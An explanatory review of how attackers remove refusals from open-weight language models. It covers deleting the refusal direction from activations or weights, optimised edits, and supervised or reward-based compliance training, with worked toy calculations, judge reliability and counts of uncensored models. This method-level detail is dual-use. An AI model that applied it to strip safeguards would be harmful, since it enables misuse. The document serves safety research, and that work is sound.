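# Removing refusal versus training in compliance: how two kinds of attack on safety-trained language models differ

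## How models learn to refuse, and two ways to undo it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Developers usually train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons, fraud or malicious software. Some developers also publish a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own machine and change its parameters, including the ones that make it refuse.

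People who want a model without refusals change it in two main ways. Refusal removal deletes the internal signal that leads the model to decline. Compliance training continues the model's training until it helps with harmful requests. The two methods can produce models that score the same on a test of harmfulness but differ in ability, in whether they still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and in how hard the change is to find or reverse. Those differences are evidence about what safety training did to the model.

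### What pretraining and safety training contribute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights. A small open-weight model has seven or eight billion of them.

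During pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Predicting a chemistry textbook or source code well takes a fair amount of chemistry or programming, so the model gains most of its knowledge at this stage, including dangerous knowledge if the text contains any. After pretraining, the model still has no consistent way of responding to requests.

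After a model's initial training, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on much less material. They have the model imitate sample answers, or they score its own answers and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of this training teaches the model to be helpful, and the part that teaches it to refuse is called safety training.

Refusal training doesn't require the model to forget anything. A model that declines to explain a dangerous synthesis scores equally well whether or not its weights still encode the synthesis. Kabir and Tiganj (2026) argue in *Behind Harmful Compliance* that safety mechanisms are "intrinsically fragile and susceptible to reversal" because developers add them to a model that already has broad abilities. Similarly, Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites a study in which one common training method taught the model to bypass its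 capacity for toxic text without removing that capacity. Still, a refusal doesn't prove that the model has the knowledge. A model may decline a question it could not have answered, and it has less to withhold if its developer kept dangerous material out of the pretraining text.

### Layers, the residual stream and directions

A model's weights are arranged in a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer uses this vector, h, and the vectors of earlier tokens to compute an update, u, and adds it to the stream, so that h becomes h + u. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the vector that leaves the last layer. Because each layer adds to the stream, whatever an early layer adds stays available to later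 layers unless one of them cancels it.

A list of d numbers, or vector, marks a point in a space of d dimensions, and a direction in that space is an arrow r of length one. The dot product h · r measures how far the point h lies along the arrow. Researchers find meaningful directions by comparing the vectors a model produces for contrasting inputs. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) pairs a question about building an explosive device at home with one about building a birdhouse at home, and does the same for other topics. In a safety-trained model, the vectors for the harmful questions cluster apart from those for the harmless ones, and an arrow from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other gives a direction that tracks harm. The refusal direction is a direction of this kind that also causes the model to refuse.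 If researchers add it to the residual stream, the model declines harmless requests, and if they delete it, the model stops declining harmful ones.

### A reason to decline and a reason to comply

To remove refusal, the attacker estimates that direction and then blocks it, either while the model runs or by editing the weights so that the layers can no longer write along it. Editing the weights this way is called "abliteration". The attacker never shows the model an answer to a harmful request. Once the refusal signal is gone, the model falls back on the general habit of answering that its developer trained into it for harmless requests.

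Compliance training shows the model harmful answers or rewards it for writing them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers word by word. In reward training, it writes its own answers, another model scores them for harmfulness, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The refusal signal may well survive this training, but a stronger tendency to answer may override it, or the signal may come to trigger something other than a refusal.

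Refusal removal takes away a signal that makes a model more likely to decline, while compliance training adds a tendency to comply. A model that has only lost the signal should otherwise resemble the original and treat a harmful request much as it treats any other. A model that has gained the tendency may also show it in situations where it wasn't trained to. Kabir and Tiganj compared the approaches by applying abliteration, supervised fine-tuning and reward training to the same two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All the altered models scored near the top of a five-point scale of harmfulness, but they differed internally.

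Outside the laboratory, a model without refusals may have been altered in both ways. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of how such models spread, describes a commercial service that commissioned a model made with both fine-tuning and an edit that removes the refusal direction. People also merge an altered model with other models to improve its reasoning.

### Four quantities behind one success rate

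Research on attacks commonly reports an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which the attack worked. "Worked" can mean several things, and which one the researchers measured matters a good deal when comparing refusal removal with compliance training.

The simplest meaning is that the model did not refuse. Harmful compliance is stricter, since the response must also give the harmful help requested. Young measured both on edited models from four families, using 972 harmful prompts. One judge labelled refusals, and a second judge labelled 75.1% of the remaining responses as harmful. By these labels, about a quarter of the responses that did not refuse were not harmful either. Gibberish explains very little of that quarter, because it made up at most 0.6% of any main model's responses. Truncation may explain more, because about two thirds of the responses that did not refuse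 reached the length limit, and some may have stopped before the harmful part. Some of the gap may also come from disagreement between the two judges.

A model can also comply but give a worthless answer. To check for this, Kabir and Tiganj counted compliant responses, then separately counted those that also passed a validity test. Their fine-tuned Llama model complied with 46.0% of the prompts in this test but gave valid harmful answers to only 30.9% of the prompts. Some studies instead include quality in their measure of compliance. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counts nonsensical output and software errors as non-compliance. This is defensible for measuring how much harm a model does, but it doesn't distinguish a broken model from a safe one.

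Researchers have to measure harm recognition, a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, by means other than reading its answers. A model that explains how to commit a fraud may have recognized the request as harmful or may have lost the ability to tell, and the explanation could read the same either way. Kabir and Tiganj asked their models to rate a harmful request rather than answer it, scoring how far it violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much actionable harm it sought. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from the model's internal activations.

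### How judges label responses

People could label refusals and harmful compliance, but there are often too many responses to label by hand. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses over 7.1 million prompt-response pairs. Researchers usually use a judge instead, a language model that receives the request, the response and a set of definitions, and returns a label. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), the judge measures refusal and harmful compliance separately by labeling whether each response declines or deflects and whether it provides operationally useful harmful content.

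A judge is reliable only to the extent that it agrees with careful people, and raw agreement can overstate its reliability. If nearly all responses belong to one class, two inattentive raters who almost always give the common label will almost always agree. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), human raters agreed on whether a text was coherent in 85.2% of cases, but κ was only 0.24 because almost every text was coherent. They agreed on whether a response gave harmful help in 89.0% of cases, with a κ of 0.80.

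On ordinary material, judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. The main judge in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses. The judge in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* agreed with one annotator at κ = 0.86 on harmful content and 0.91 on refusal. Refusal seems the easier of the two to label. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three additional judges agreed with the main ones on 94% to 95% of refusal labels but on only 85% to 91% of compliance labels. However, the two sets of responses differed, and these percentages are not corrected for chance.

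Borderline answers are harder to judge. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses from a sample that deliberately over-represented cases on which automatic judges disagreed. Even after they reconciled their labels, only 132 responses counted as clear refusals or clear harmful compliance. Of those 132, the judge model GPT-4o classified 103 correctly and Llama-Guard 102. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges detect explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

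The choice of judge can matter more than any of this. Sokhansanj compared five candidate judges with his own labels on 300 responses, and their agreement with him on whether the model had complied ranged from 68.3% to 99.7%. He used the best one, GPT-5, which also matched his six-way classification on 99.3% of responses. Two human raters usually agree less than that, even on simpler questions, so the figure may partly reflect a similarity between how this one annotator and this one model read the categories. A gap of a few points between two attacks may come from the judge, but a gap between 20% and 80% is unlikely to.

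### Why counting refusal phrases misleads

An older method, which takes less compute, doesn't use a judge and instead searches each response for stock phrases such as "I cannot". It misses some refusals and mistakes some compliance for refusal. Examples in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* are soft refusals, which deflect without a stock phrase, and compliance that opens with a safety warning. Messenger adds that "I won't" may appear inside a message that the user asked the model to draft. Messenger still uses phrase matching but searches only the first 250 characters, where real refusals usually appear. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a phrase detector labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the soft refusals.

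Counting refusal phrases is less reliable on altered models, and Young has the clearest evidence. A list of 33 refusal phrases and a judge model disagreed about roughly 8% of responses from ten unaltered models (κ = 0.73) and roughly 28% of responses from 32 models after refusal removal (κ = 0.40). Two judge models still agreed well with each other on edited models (κ = 0.82). Much of the disagreement between the list and the judge came from long answers that complied and then added a disclaimer, which the list counted as refusals. On eight edited models that other people had published, phrase counting gave a refusal rate of 22.9% and the judge gave 6.4%.

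Reading only the first 100 tokens removed the bias on average, but the two methods still differed by 7 percentage points on a typical model, in either direction. It is unclear which method was right, because Young had no human labels for the edited models and two judge models can make the same mistake. But a phrase count that works well enough on an original model is much less useful on an edited one, which is where studies of refusal removal need it.

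### How common altered models are

Most altered models circulate through Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Sokhansanj searched it for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts up to 9 September 2025. The repositories had some 43 million recorded downloads, about as many as one popular unaltered model. Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the altered models on 50 unsafe prompts, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models. Messenger cites the number of repositories as a reason to build detection tools.

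The count of 8,608 may include models whose refusals were never changed, because the search terms included "roleplay". It may also count the same model more than once, since a repository is often a repackaged copy of somebody else's model. For the period from January 2024 to early March 2026, 10a Labs counted 12,360 repositories connected with the removal of safety training, of which 3,471 held original altered models and 8,164 held compressed copies for ordinary computers. A language model sorted the repositories, and nobody checked a sample by hand.

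Refusal removal has grown as a share of altered models. Before November 2025, when a program that automates refusal removal came into use, producers published about 89 original altered models a month. Afterwards, they published about 338 a month. They used the program to make 54% of new originals in early 2026. A fifth of all originals showed no sign of how they were made, so the full split between refusal removal and compliance training is unknown.

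The most recent figure is lower. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as altered in this way. Counting tags is narrower than a keyword search that includes copies, so the lower figure is not evidence that the practice has declined. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to generate malicious code or gain unauthorised access. In early October the site removed one altered model that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations, but many others with similar descriptions were still available in November.

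## How deleting the refusal direction works

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that one direction in the residual stream was enough to switch refusal off or on in 13 chat models. The method uses only averages, dot products and subtraction, so a three-dimensional example can show every step.

### Estimating the direction

The attacker runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the residual stream just before each reply begins. The attacker then averages the recorded vectors in each set and subtracts the harmless mean from the harmful mean. For example, if the harmful mean is (4, 5, 2) and the harmless mean is (1, 1, 2), the difference is (3, 4, 0). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

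Averaging cancels most of the variation between individual requests and keeps all the differences between the two sets, including any unrelated to harm. If the harmful requests are mostly about computers and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, r will partly reflect the topic.

The means also differ from layer to layer, so a model has many candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that did most to stop refusal when they deleted it and to cause refusal when they added it, while changing other behaviour as little as possible. They then tested it on requests they had not used to choose it.

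### Removing it from activations or from weights

Take a residual-stream vector h = (2, 1, 5). Its dot product with r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2, so its component along r is 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Deleting the direction means subtracting that component:

h' = h − (r · h)r = (0.8, −0.6, 5)

The dot product of h' with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing remains along r. The third number is unchanged because r's third number is 0. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, the deletion also leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. Arditi and colleagues repeated the deletion at every layer and for every token, since a later layer could otherwise write the direction back.

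The same result can be had by editing the weights. A layer computes its update u by multiplying some internal vector x by a matrix W, so that u = Wx. The attacker replaces W with

W' = (I − r rᵀ)W

where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged and r rᵀ is the matrix that picks out the component along r. The edited layer then adds u − (r · u)r to the stream, which is the earlier formula applied to the update. If the attacker edits every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that turns tokens into their starting vectors, nothing ever enters the stream along r. Arditi and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to deleting the direction while the model runs. It is a low-rank edit of the smallest possible kind, because every column of the subtracted matrix is a multiple of r.

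The equivalence fails in some newer designs, which multiply each coordinate of an update by its own fixed factor before adding it to the stream. With factors of 1, 2 and 1, the cleaned update (0.8, −0.6, 5) becomes (0.8, −1.2, 5), and its component along r goes from 0 to −0.48. Four of the eight larger models in Young's comparison work this way. When Young corrected one version of the edit for this rescaling, refusal rates fell by 3.1 to 19.9 percentage points on all four, but two lost a good deal of general ability.

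Calculating the refusal direction r requires harmful requests but no harmful replies, so the edited model can answer only from what it had already learned. If it never learned how to synthesize a particular chemical, deleting r does not add that knowledge.

### The causal evidence

The 13 models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Unmodified, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Deleting r sharply lowered their refusal rates, and a judge model found unsafe content in the replies. This result alone would be weak evidence about r, because damaging almost any important part of a model might disturb its refusals.

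The opposite experiment gives stronger evidence. Arditi and colleagues added the difference between the means, without scaling it to length one, to the stream while the models processed 100 harmless requests. In the toy example, this moves the harmless mean (1, 1, 2) to the harmful mean (4, 5, 2). The models began to refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B refused on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

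That reply also suggests that the name "refusal direction" may overstate what is known about what the direction represents. A model that declines on the grounds that yoga is dangerous behaves as if the added vector meant "this is harmful" and the refusal followed from that. Arditi and colleagues say that it is unclear what their directions mean and that the directions could represent harm or danger. They use "refusal direction" to describe the direction's effect.

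They also found that the direction is involved in an attack that changes no weights. Certain strings of near-gibberish, added to the end of a harmful request, make a model comply. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, one such string reduced the activation along r to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The string did this by shifting the attention of the relevant parts of the model from the request to itself. The result comes from one string and one model, but it indicates that r is part of the model's ordinary mechanism for refusing, not just a place where an outsider can interfere.

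Deletion worked less well on Llama-2 models that kept their default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. On 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful compliance, these edited models gave harmful help only 4% to 23% of the time, compared with 61% to 80% without the prompt. The edited Qwen models did so 78% to 84% of the time. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the system prompt, so it offers little protection in practice. But the result shows that a model can still have other ways of refusing after the edit. Further tests suggested that the safety wording in Llama's prompt did not fully account for the difference between the Llama and Qwen models.

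*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* later extended the result beyond transformers by testing Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of accessing earlier tokens directly. Deleting its refusal direction raised attack success to 41.5%, against 9.0% for a random direction. Directions taken from a Llama and a Mistral model, and rotated to fit Falcon-Mamba's activations, worked as well as its own, at 44.0% and 45.0%. The three models therefore represent refusal similarly, despite having different designs and developers. The reverse transfer, from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral, worked poorly. It gave 92.5% attack success, but only 3.0% of those replies were coherent.

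### Whether newer models resist

Developers have known about refusal removal since mid-2024, so later models might withstand it better, and some practitioners report that they do. Young tested this on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family, by applying several direction-based edits to both. Every edit had the same number of search attempts and the same limit on how much it could change the model's first word on harmless requests. A judge counted how many of the 972 harmful prompts each edited model still refused.

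| Older and newer release | Change in refusal before editing | Change in refusal after direction-based removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 |

Each figure is the newer release's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points, and the last column averages the direction-based methods. After the edit, newer releases refused between 1 point less and 37 points more than older ones. In both Qwen pairs, the newer model refused more by about the same margin before and after the edit, so the edit was roughly as effective on both releases. The newer Mistral model refused far more than its predecessor before the edit and slightly less after it.

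Only the OLMo pair, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives good evidence of increased resistance. The two models refused almost equally often before the edit, and a gap appeared only afterward. Their increase was also the only one larger than the variation between repeated runs by both of Young's estimates of that variation. Those estimates matter because Young edited each of the larger models only once per method. On the small Qwen pair, repeating the search from a different random start changed the remaining refusal by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. The Gemma result depended on the prompts. The newer model kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one on Young's own set of requests for malicious code, but 6.8 points less on the public test sets.

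Nobody has established why OLMo resisted. Young cites a study of a smaller OLMo model in which training on more varied openings for refusals spread the refusal signal over more dimensions and made removing a single direction less effective. Later layers may also compensate for what an edit removes, or the method may estimate the direction badly. On Gemma-4-31B, the plain mean-difference edit failed: refusal was 90.1%, compared with 89.3% in the original. Researchers who saw a similar failure on an earlier Gemma model attributed it to a few coordinates with extremely large values, which dominate the averages and skew r towards those coordinates. Young did not test that explanation, but a better edit did work on the same model.

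The refusal that remained in these experiments reflects what a limited search could achieve. For several of the same models, edited versions published by other people had lower refusal rates than Young's best versions, with 0.7% against 10.8% for Olmo-3.1-32B and 1.4% against 14.0% for Qwen3.8-27B. The newer OLMo model was harder to edit with a fixed amount of effort, but editing could still remove almost all of its refusal.

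### Uneven effects across kinds of harm

An overall refusal rate can hide large differences between topics. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied the same standard method to 24 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters. They estimated each model's refusal direction from cybersecurity requests and edited only some of its layers, so that refusal would weaken without necessarily disappearing. On average, refusal fell by 22.3 points for misinformation, 15.5 for cybercrime, 14.0 for harassment, 13.3 for chemical and biological topics, 12.3 for other illegal activity and 8.2 for copyright. In some models, copyright refusals became more common.

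Similarity between the refusal directions for different topics explains part of this. The paper estimated a separate direction for each topic in five of the models and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Violence and illegal goods had a similarity of 0.94, while cybersecurity's similarity to the other topics was between 0.56 and 0.70. Deleting one direction from another leaves √(1 − c²) of the second direction's length, where c is their similarity. At 0.94, about a third remains, so removing refusals about violence would also remove most refusals about illegal goods. At 0.60, which is within the range for cybersecurity, four fifths remains.

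On that account, a cybersecurity direction should have affected cybercrime most, but it affected misinformation more. Hadetskyi and colleagues suggest that models treat some topics as more harmful than others, so a smaller change is enough to make a model comply with requests on the less serious ones. The effects would then be uneven even if every topic used the same direction, because weakening the refusal signal slightly would let through only the requests that the model barely refuses.

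The most selective result came from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On the study's own prompts, refusal of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, while the edited model still refused 75% of requests about violence and all of the requests for explicit content, though there were only 16 of those. The edit was much less effective on prompts from public benchmarks, where refusal of cybercrime requests fell from 88% to 51%. In the study, compliance weakened as requests became less like the ones used to find the direction. The edit therefore removed something narrower than refusal of cybersecurity requests in general, and a different sample of requests might have changed which ones the model still refused.

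Size did not predict which models were vulnerable. Refusal fell by up to 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B, by 1.4 in Qwen3-14B, and not at all in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion parameters. Hadetskyi and colleagues consider the method of safety training the best predictor. Models trained on pairs of better and worse answers typically lost about 30 points, while models trained with one form of reward training lost 5 to 8. However, all the models in the latter group are Qwen3 models, so the smaller losses could be due to the developer rather than the method. Losses also varied widely within the Qwen3 family, which counts against a simple rule. Hadetskyi and colleagues detected refusals by matching phrases, which Young found unreliable on edited models. A model that resists this recipe may also be vulnerable to others. Other published methods do remove refusal from Mistral-Large, though across all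 topics at once.

### Several directions, and protection for harmless behaviour

If deleting one direction doesn't stop a model from refusing, an attacker can delete several. One way to find them is to sort harmful requests into clusters by their activations and compute a direction for each cluster. Another is to take the directions along which harmful and harmless activations differ most. If the directions r₁, r₂, … are at right angles to each other, the formula becomes h' = h − (r₁ · h)r₁ − (r₂ · h)r₂ − …, and each additional term removes more of the residual stream.

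Two papers suggest that refusal involves more than one direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for lack of ability or information, and found them distinct. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions they sampled affected refusal. They also showed that two directions at right angles may not be independent. Deleting one weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them, so they searched for directions that did not affect each other in this way. In a small Gemma model, deleting at least four of these together worked better than deleting the mean difference, whereas deleting several mean differences from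 different layers brought no improvement. Researchers still disagree about whether refusal is fundamentally one thing or many.

Other variants try to spare harmless behaviour. In the toy example, the harmless mean (1, 1, 2) has a component of 1.4 along r and the harmful mean has 6.4. Deletion sets both to zero, so it alters harmless requests too, and it lowers harmful ones below the harmless level of 1.4. One remedy is to tilt r until it is at right angles to the harmless mean, so that deleting it leaves the average harmless vector unchanged. Another is to restore the original size of the weights after the edit, so that later layers receive signals of the usual strength. A stricter version forbids any change that would affect a chosen set of harmless requests, but if harmful and harmless requests share directions, this rule also blocks the removal of refusal.

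In Young's comparison, protecting the model from side effects mattered more than the number of directions deleted. An edit that combined tilting with restored weight sizes left less refusal than the plain mean difference on all ten models. On Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, it left 3.9%, compared with 47.4%. This is probably because Young limited the side effects of every edit, so an edit with fewer side effects could be stronger before it reached the limit. Deleting four directions gave less consistent results, leaving 3.7% refusal on the older Mistral model, less than either single-direction edit, but 42.7% on Qwen2.5-32B.

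### Optimised edits and the line with training

The methods so far assume that refusal lies along a few directions. Another approach looks for a change that would make harmful requests produce the activations that harmless ones do. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob, 2026) treats the two sets of activations as clouds of points. Deleting r flattens the harmful cloud along one axis, even though the harmless cloud has some spread along that axis. The paper's map, h' = Ah + b, instead moves the centre of the harmful cloud onto the centre of the harmless one and reshapes it to match, with the smallest total movement. If the clouds already have the same shape, A changes nothing and the map only shifts the harmful cloud, taking (4, 5, 2) to (1, 1, 2) in the toy example.

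On Llama-2-13B, the map raised attack success to 79.3%, from 46.5% with single-direction deletion, even though it altered only one layer. On Qwen2.5-32B, deletion succeeded 57.6% of the time, compared with 45.8% for a one-layer map and 75.9% for a two-layer map. Matching the clouds in more dimensions eventually ruined the text. On Llama-2-13B, stock refusal phrases disappeared, but the share of harmful answers also fell.

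Nanfack and colleagues calculate their map directly from averages and spreads, whereas the optimised edit in Young's comparison uses an optimiser to search for a low-rank change to each matrix it edits. The search aims to keep the matrix's outputs for harmless requests the same, while moving its outputs for harmful requests towards the harmless ones and away from where they started. The optimised edit left 0.6% refusal on Gemma-4-31B and 10.8% on Olmo-3.1-32B, compared with 40.4% and 41.7% for the best direction-based edit on each model. On Qwen3.8-27B it did worse, leaving 40.4% against 14.0%. Each figure comes from a single run, and somebody else's version of the same edit to that Qwen model left 26.4%.

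This procedure can fairly be called training, because an optimiser adjusts weights until the error on a set of examples is small. The result is a low-rank edit, which is also how many people store the results of fine-tuning. The procedure still differs from compliance training in its target. It pushes one matrix at a time towards outputs that the same model already produces for harmless requests, and it uses no harmful answers.

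Wollschläger and colleagues use a method closer to training in compliance. They find their direction by gradient descent, as in ordinary training, and part of the error they reduce is the model's failure to produce given answers to harmful requests. The model itself generates those answers with the mean-difference direction deleted. A further term penalises any change in its replies to harmless requests. Harmful text therefore serves as a target, but the weights stay frozen and they learn only a single vector of a few thousand numbers. Deleting that vector can remove a component from the residual stream but can't store a new answer.

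To decide whether an edit counts as refusal removal or compliance training, it is therefore more useful to ask what the optimiser aims at and how much it can change than whether one was used. Plain deletion changes only one direction, so there is good reason to expect the rest of the model to remain intact. There is less reason to expect this of an edit with more freedom, because making harmful requests produce the same outputs as harmless ones may also erase distinctions that the model used for other purposes.

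## How training a model to comply works

The attacks differ in how much information they give the model about the answer to a harmful request. Refusal removal gives it none, reward training gives it a score for each of its own answers, and supervised fine-tuning gives it the full text of an answer.

This ordering limits what each attack can teach. Refusal removal and reward training rely on what the model can already produce, while supervised fine-tuning could in principle add a fact the model never learned. An invented example with two outcomes shows where these limits come from.

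### Removing a signal in a two-outcome example

A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each token it could output next. The probability of a token with logit z is e^z divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the tokens' logits. Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request with only two tokens, one that starts a refusal and has a logit of 4, and one that starts a compliant answer and has a logit of 0. The probability of complying is then 1 / (1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.018.

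Suppose that the refusal signal contributes 5 to the refusing logit. Deleting the signal lowers that logit to −1, and the probability of complying rises to 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. The words that follow a compliant opening are as likely as before. If the model would have answered correctly half the time after such an opening, the overall chance of a correct answer rises from 0.009 to 0.37. If it would have answered correctly only one time in a thousand, the overall chance stays below 0.001, because deleting the signal taught the model nothing about the subject.

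### Imitating a given answer

Supervised fine-tuning reduces an error called cross-entropy. For a request x and a given answer with tokens y₁, y₂, …, the error is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the request and the part of the answer that comes before. A token that the model considers certain adds nothing to the error, and an unlikely token adds a lot. In the two-outcome example, a compliant opening adds −log 0.018 = 4.0.

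A small training step widens the gap between the two logits in favour of complying, at a rate proportional to 1 − p. This is 0.98 at the start, close to its maximum of 1, so imitation pushes hardest towards whatever the model is least likely to write. The sum also includes every word after the opening, so training makes the rest of the given answer more likely too. Imitation can therefore teach content, along with the errors and style of whoever wrote the answers. This is one possible reason it tends to damage general ability more than the other attacks do.

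### Scoring the model's own answers

For each request, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a score, r. Microsoft (2026), describing its own researchers' version, explains that answers which carry out the harmful request more directly score higher than cautious answers or refusals. The training then converts each score into a group-relative advantage,

A = (r − m) / s

where m is the mean score of the group and s is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and, in most versions, makes answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in a group of four complies and scores 1, and three refuse and score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The compliant answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each refusal has one of −0.58.

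If all four answers refuse, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all four comply equally well. Reward training works only when scores vary within the group, so it can only strengthen answers that the model already produces at least occasionally. At a compliance probability of 0.018, a group of ten answers has a 17% chance of containing a compliant one, and a group of forty has a 52% chance. If the probability were one in a million, only about one in 100,000 groups of ten would contain a compliant answer.

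Reward training also differs from imitation in the size of its push. With two outcomes and a large group, the average push towards complying is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.13 at the start of the example, compared with 0.98 for imitation. It peaks at 0.5 when the model complies half the time and approaches zero when compliance is very rare or almost certain. Reward training should therefore start slowly on a model that refuses firmly and then speed up. Graded scores help it start, because a half-hearted refusal can score higher than a flat one before the model has complied at all.

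*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves a general version of this for rewards that mark an answer as right or wrong. Group-relative training ends up with a model that has a higher probability of success than the starting model, so it amplifies an existing probability.

Experiments on harmful requests fit this account. *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied reward training to five open-weight models, using harmful requests without example answers. Sampling more answers per request raised attack success on Qwen3-8B, which the paper classes as strongly aligned, from 84.0% to 94.1%. It made almost no difference on Llama-3-8B (96.9% and 97.0%), which was easier to train to comply.

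Liu and colleagues also tried to undo the attack by reversing the scores, so that refusals scored highest. On a DeepSeek model that had no dedicated safety training, this lowered attack success from 29.1% to 0.4%. On the Llama model they had already attacked, it lowered attack success only from 96.9% to 96.5%. They conclude that reward training breaks safety training more easily than it restores it. Judging by the formula, a narrower explanation may be that the Llama model almost never refused, so the training had almost no refusals to reward. The reversed training did lower the Llama model's score for ordinary helpfulness, from 7.7 to 2.7 out of 10. Dividing by a very small standard deviation may have contributed to this drop, because it turns trivial differences between scores into large advantages.

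### Information supplied and success

A score carries far less information than a text. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, examines how much training a low-rank edit can store. It estimates that imitation supplies information in proportion to the length of the answer, while this kind of reward training supplies a roughly constant amount per answer. If answers are thousands of tokens long, reward training supplies about a thousand times less information per token. In the company's experiments on mathematics problems, models whose edits were confined to one direction per weight matrix learned as much from rewards as models in which every weight could change.

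These counts are rough. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay on this comparison, puts the maximum for imitation at log V bits per token, where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, that is about 17 bits. But a token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 supplies only 0.15 bits, and much of any fluent text is predictable. The success of reward training long puzzled the essay's author because of such counts, which are a poor guide to how far a model's behaviour will change.

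In Liu and colleagues' comparison, reward training produced more harmful compliance than supervised fine-tuning, even though it gave the model less information. On Llama-3-8B, 96.9% of responses received the highest harmfulness score after reward training, compared with 84.3% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training, which shows the model two complete answers to each request and makes one more likely relative to the other, reached only 42.4%. It supplies at least as much text as supervised fine-tuning, but the resulting model tended to repeat the harmful request instead of answering it.

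Reward training also changed the model less than supervised fine-tuning did. Liu and colleagues measured how far each attack moved the model's output probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On harmful requests it was 0.03 after reward training and 0.18 after supervised fine-tuning, and on ordinary tasks it was 0.02 and 0.13. This makes sense because reward training selects among answers the model itself wrote, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate answers from another source.

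These results show that the models needed no harmful answers from outside to give answers that judges rated as very harmful, but not that training on scores generally works better than training on texts. Liu and colleagues trained their models to score highly with one judge and then tested them with another judge on a similar scale, which favours reward training. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that they did not fully match the two kinds of training in the size or number of updates. They also had to choose when to stop supervised fine-tuning, because stopping early left the model less compliant and continuing damaged it more.

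### Fine-tuning compared with model editing

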